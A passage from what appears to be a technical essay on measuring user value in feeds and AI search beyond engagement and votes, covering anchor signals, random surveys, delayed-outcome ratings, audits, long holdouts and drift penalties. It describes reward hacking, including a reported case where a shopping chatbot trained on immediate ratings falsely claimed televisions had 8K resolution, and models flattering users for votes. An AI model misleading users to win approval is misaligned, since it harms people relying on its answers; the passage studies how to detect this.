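| Long-running holdouts | Effects that build up slowly | Harm that doesn't change behaviour | Social and video feeds |
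| Limits on training | Extreme exploitation of the reward | Errors in answers the model already gives | In use in AI search, with little comparison of strengths |

### Inferring value from several behaviours

The anchor method of Milli and colleagues uses one trusted signal to interpret the others, so nobody has to decide in advance what copying or regenerating an answer means. For example, suppose 10% of dissatisfied users press a "factually wrong" button and satisfied users never do. If 1% of the people who copy an answer also press the button, about 10% of the people who copy were dissatisfied. If 6% of the people who regenerate an answer press it, about 60% of that group were dissatisfied.

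The calculation works only if dissatisfied users are equally likely to press the button whatever else they have done. On Twitter they weren't, because people often opened a notification before deciding to press "See less often". In a model that left this out, a click lowered the estimated chance that the user valued the item from 50% to 32%. Once the researchers accounted for it, a click raised the estimate to 65%.

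The model could also learn from combinations of behaviors. When a user stayed in the app for a long time, the estimated chance that they valued the notification was 91% if it had brought them there, but 64% if they had clicked on it while already in the app. These estimates rest on rough assumptions, including that users valued half of the notifications Twitter's algorithm chose and none of those sent at random.

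Milli and colleagues tested their measure by checking that its rankings of behaviours made sense. They didn't judge it by engagement, since they had designed it to differ from engagement. They also recommended two stronger tests that they didn't run: whether the measure predicts users' survey answers, and whether complaints and departures increase after a system starts optimising it.

### Asking a random sample of users

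A survey shown at random reaches people who would never vote. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking viewers how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's earlier behaviour-based rules identified a video as a true interest, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a model trained on the survey. In a test on more than 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4% and cut low ones by 6.84%. Better survey results were expected, because the ranking had learned to predict that survey. Violations of Meta's content rules also fell by 0.34%, which is a small change but more independent evidence.

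People who answer a survey still differ from those who skip it. In *Retentive Relevance*, another Meta project, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues weighted answers by the estimated chance that each kind of user would respond, much as engineers weight clicks by the chance of examination. They also showed the survey after videos that people had skipped. They asked whether viewers were likely to return for more posts like the one they had just seen, and the answers predicted next-day visits better than answers to questions about interest or time well spent. This is a doubtful advantage for an operator worried about user interest, because it ties the survey more closely to return visits, which can themselves mislead.

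*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports what specialists from seven large platforms said at a workshop. Five of the platforms already used surveys about single items. One said that its models' predictions of people's answers typically correlated with the actual answers at only about 0.2. Wording also matters, since most people will agree that a post was "worth your time". Surveys about satisfaction with a whole platform rarely detected the effect of a ranking change, even with very large samples.

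In AI search, Wang and colleagues asked users to rate an overview and, if they were satisfied or dissatisfied, to give their reasons. Reasons can help explain ambiguous behaviour, such as a long visit to a web page. But the ratings had almost no relation to faithfulness, so a survey given straight after the answer can miss the same errors as a vote.

### Waiting for the outcome

The traveller to Padua would give a more informative rating after the trip. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this idea with simulated customers who asked a chatbot for shopping advice. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. The outcome scored −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked a required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought a suitable product at a good price.

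When customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training raised their ratings while their true outcome scores fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though none did. When customers learned how the purchase had turned out before giving their rating, ratings and outcomes improved together, and the chatbot said that no product qualified. A language model simulated those outcomes. Its predictions could be wrong, but they didn't depend on what the chatbot had said, so the chatbot couldn't improve them by misleading the customer. The researchers also report better outcomes and higher satisfaction in a study with people.

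A search operator could simulate consequences in the same way, or ask real users weeks later. Asking users gives slow and incomplete data. Someone who took poor medical advice may never learn that it was poor, and a traveller who arrives late may blame the conference rather than the search answer.

### Auditing the answers that users liked

Experts can check facts that users don't, but they can read only a few answers. Highly rated answers deserve particular attention because training will produce more like them. Miroyan and colleagues found that votes favour answers with more citations, so a highly rated answer with many citations may still be wrong. Similarly, an internal Facebook analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that the posts with the widest reach were more likely than average to strike users as "bad for the world".

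Audits need to be large to detect rare errors. If 1% of highly rated answers contain a serious mistake, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing no such answers. An operator would need to check about 2,300 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. Such a rise during training would be a strong sign of reward hacking, especially if approval was also rising.

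Using two groups of annotators, as RedNote did, could be a cheaper way to find useful cases. If people who see only the answer approve of it but people who also see the evidence reject it, the answer probably has a fault that users would miss. The method is less suited to finding a system that misleads only a few susceptible users.

### Keeping a comparison group for months

Platforms usually test a change for a week or two, but the results can reverse over a longer period. A *holdout* can reveal this by keeping some users on the old version for much longer. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which Facebook switched off several measures against low-quality content for a group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time fell by 0.5%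 in the first three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

AI search could show the same pattern if users need time to discover that pleasing answers are unreliable. To detect it, a trial has to keep each person in one group. DMA's trial lasted several months but assigned each session separately. One person could therefore have used both rerankers, so the trial couldn't measure how either affected later use. RedNote assigned people by user ID, which would allow a long-running holdout.

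The operator also has to count the people who leave. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the share of people who choose to use a platform provides information about its value that can't be found in current users' engagement. Suppose 100 people each make five searches a week. After a change, 40 of them leave and the other 60 make seven searches each. Searches per active user rise by 40%, but total searches fall from 500 to 420.

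A holdout still misses harm that doesn't change what people do. While the holdout runs, the comparison group also goes without any real improvement.

### Limiting how far training goes

Operators can also stop training early or penalise drift from the starting model, but a weak penalty still allows large changes. RedNote used a penalty coefficient of 0.01 and reports results for no other value. With that coefficient, by the formula e^(*r*/β) given earlier, a reward advantage of 0.1 would eventually multiply the odds in an answer's favour by about 22,000. GRPO weakens the penalty further because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the differences between rewards. RedNote's protection against reward hacking must therefore have come mainly from the quality of the reward and from when training stopped.

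A stronger penalty doesn't always solve the problem. *Multi-Reward Hacking*, by Li and colleagues, cites work by Kwa and colleagues in which a drift penalty alone failed because the reward overrated a few outputs by an enormous margin. A model can raise its average reward by making such outputs very slightly more likely, which adds almost no penalty. Scores that can't exceed 1, like RedNote's, prevent this extreme case but not ordinary errors in the reward.

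Large drift during training can also warn that a reward is easy to exploit. Li and colleagues trained models on each reward separately for 300 steps before combining them. In mathematics, the easily exploited rewards moved the models between 2.8 and 23 times as far per token as the correctness reward did. An AI search operator could run the same short test with votes as the only reward and inspect the answers if the model moved unusually far. A small movement wouldn't prove that votes were safe to train on, because a model that already flatters its users may need little change to win more votes.
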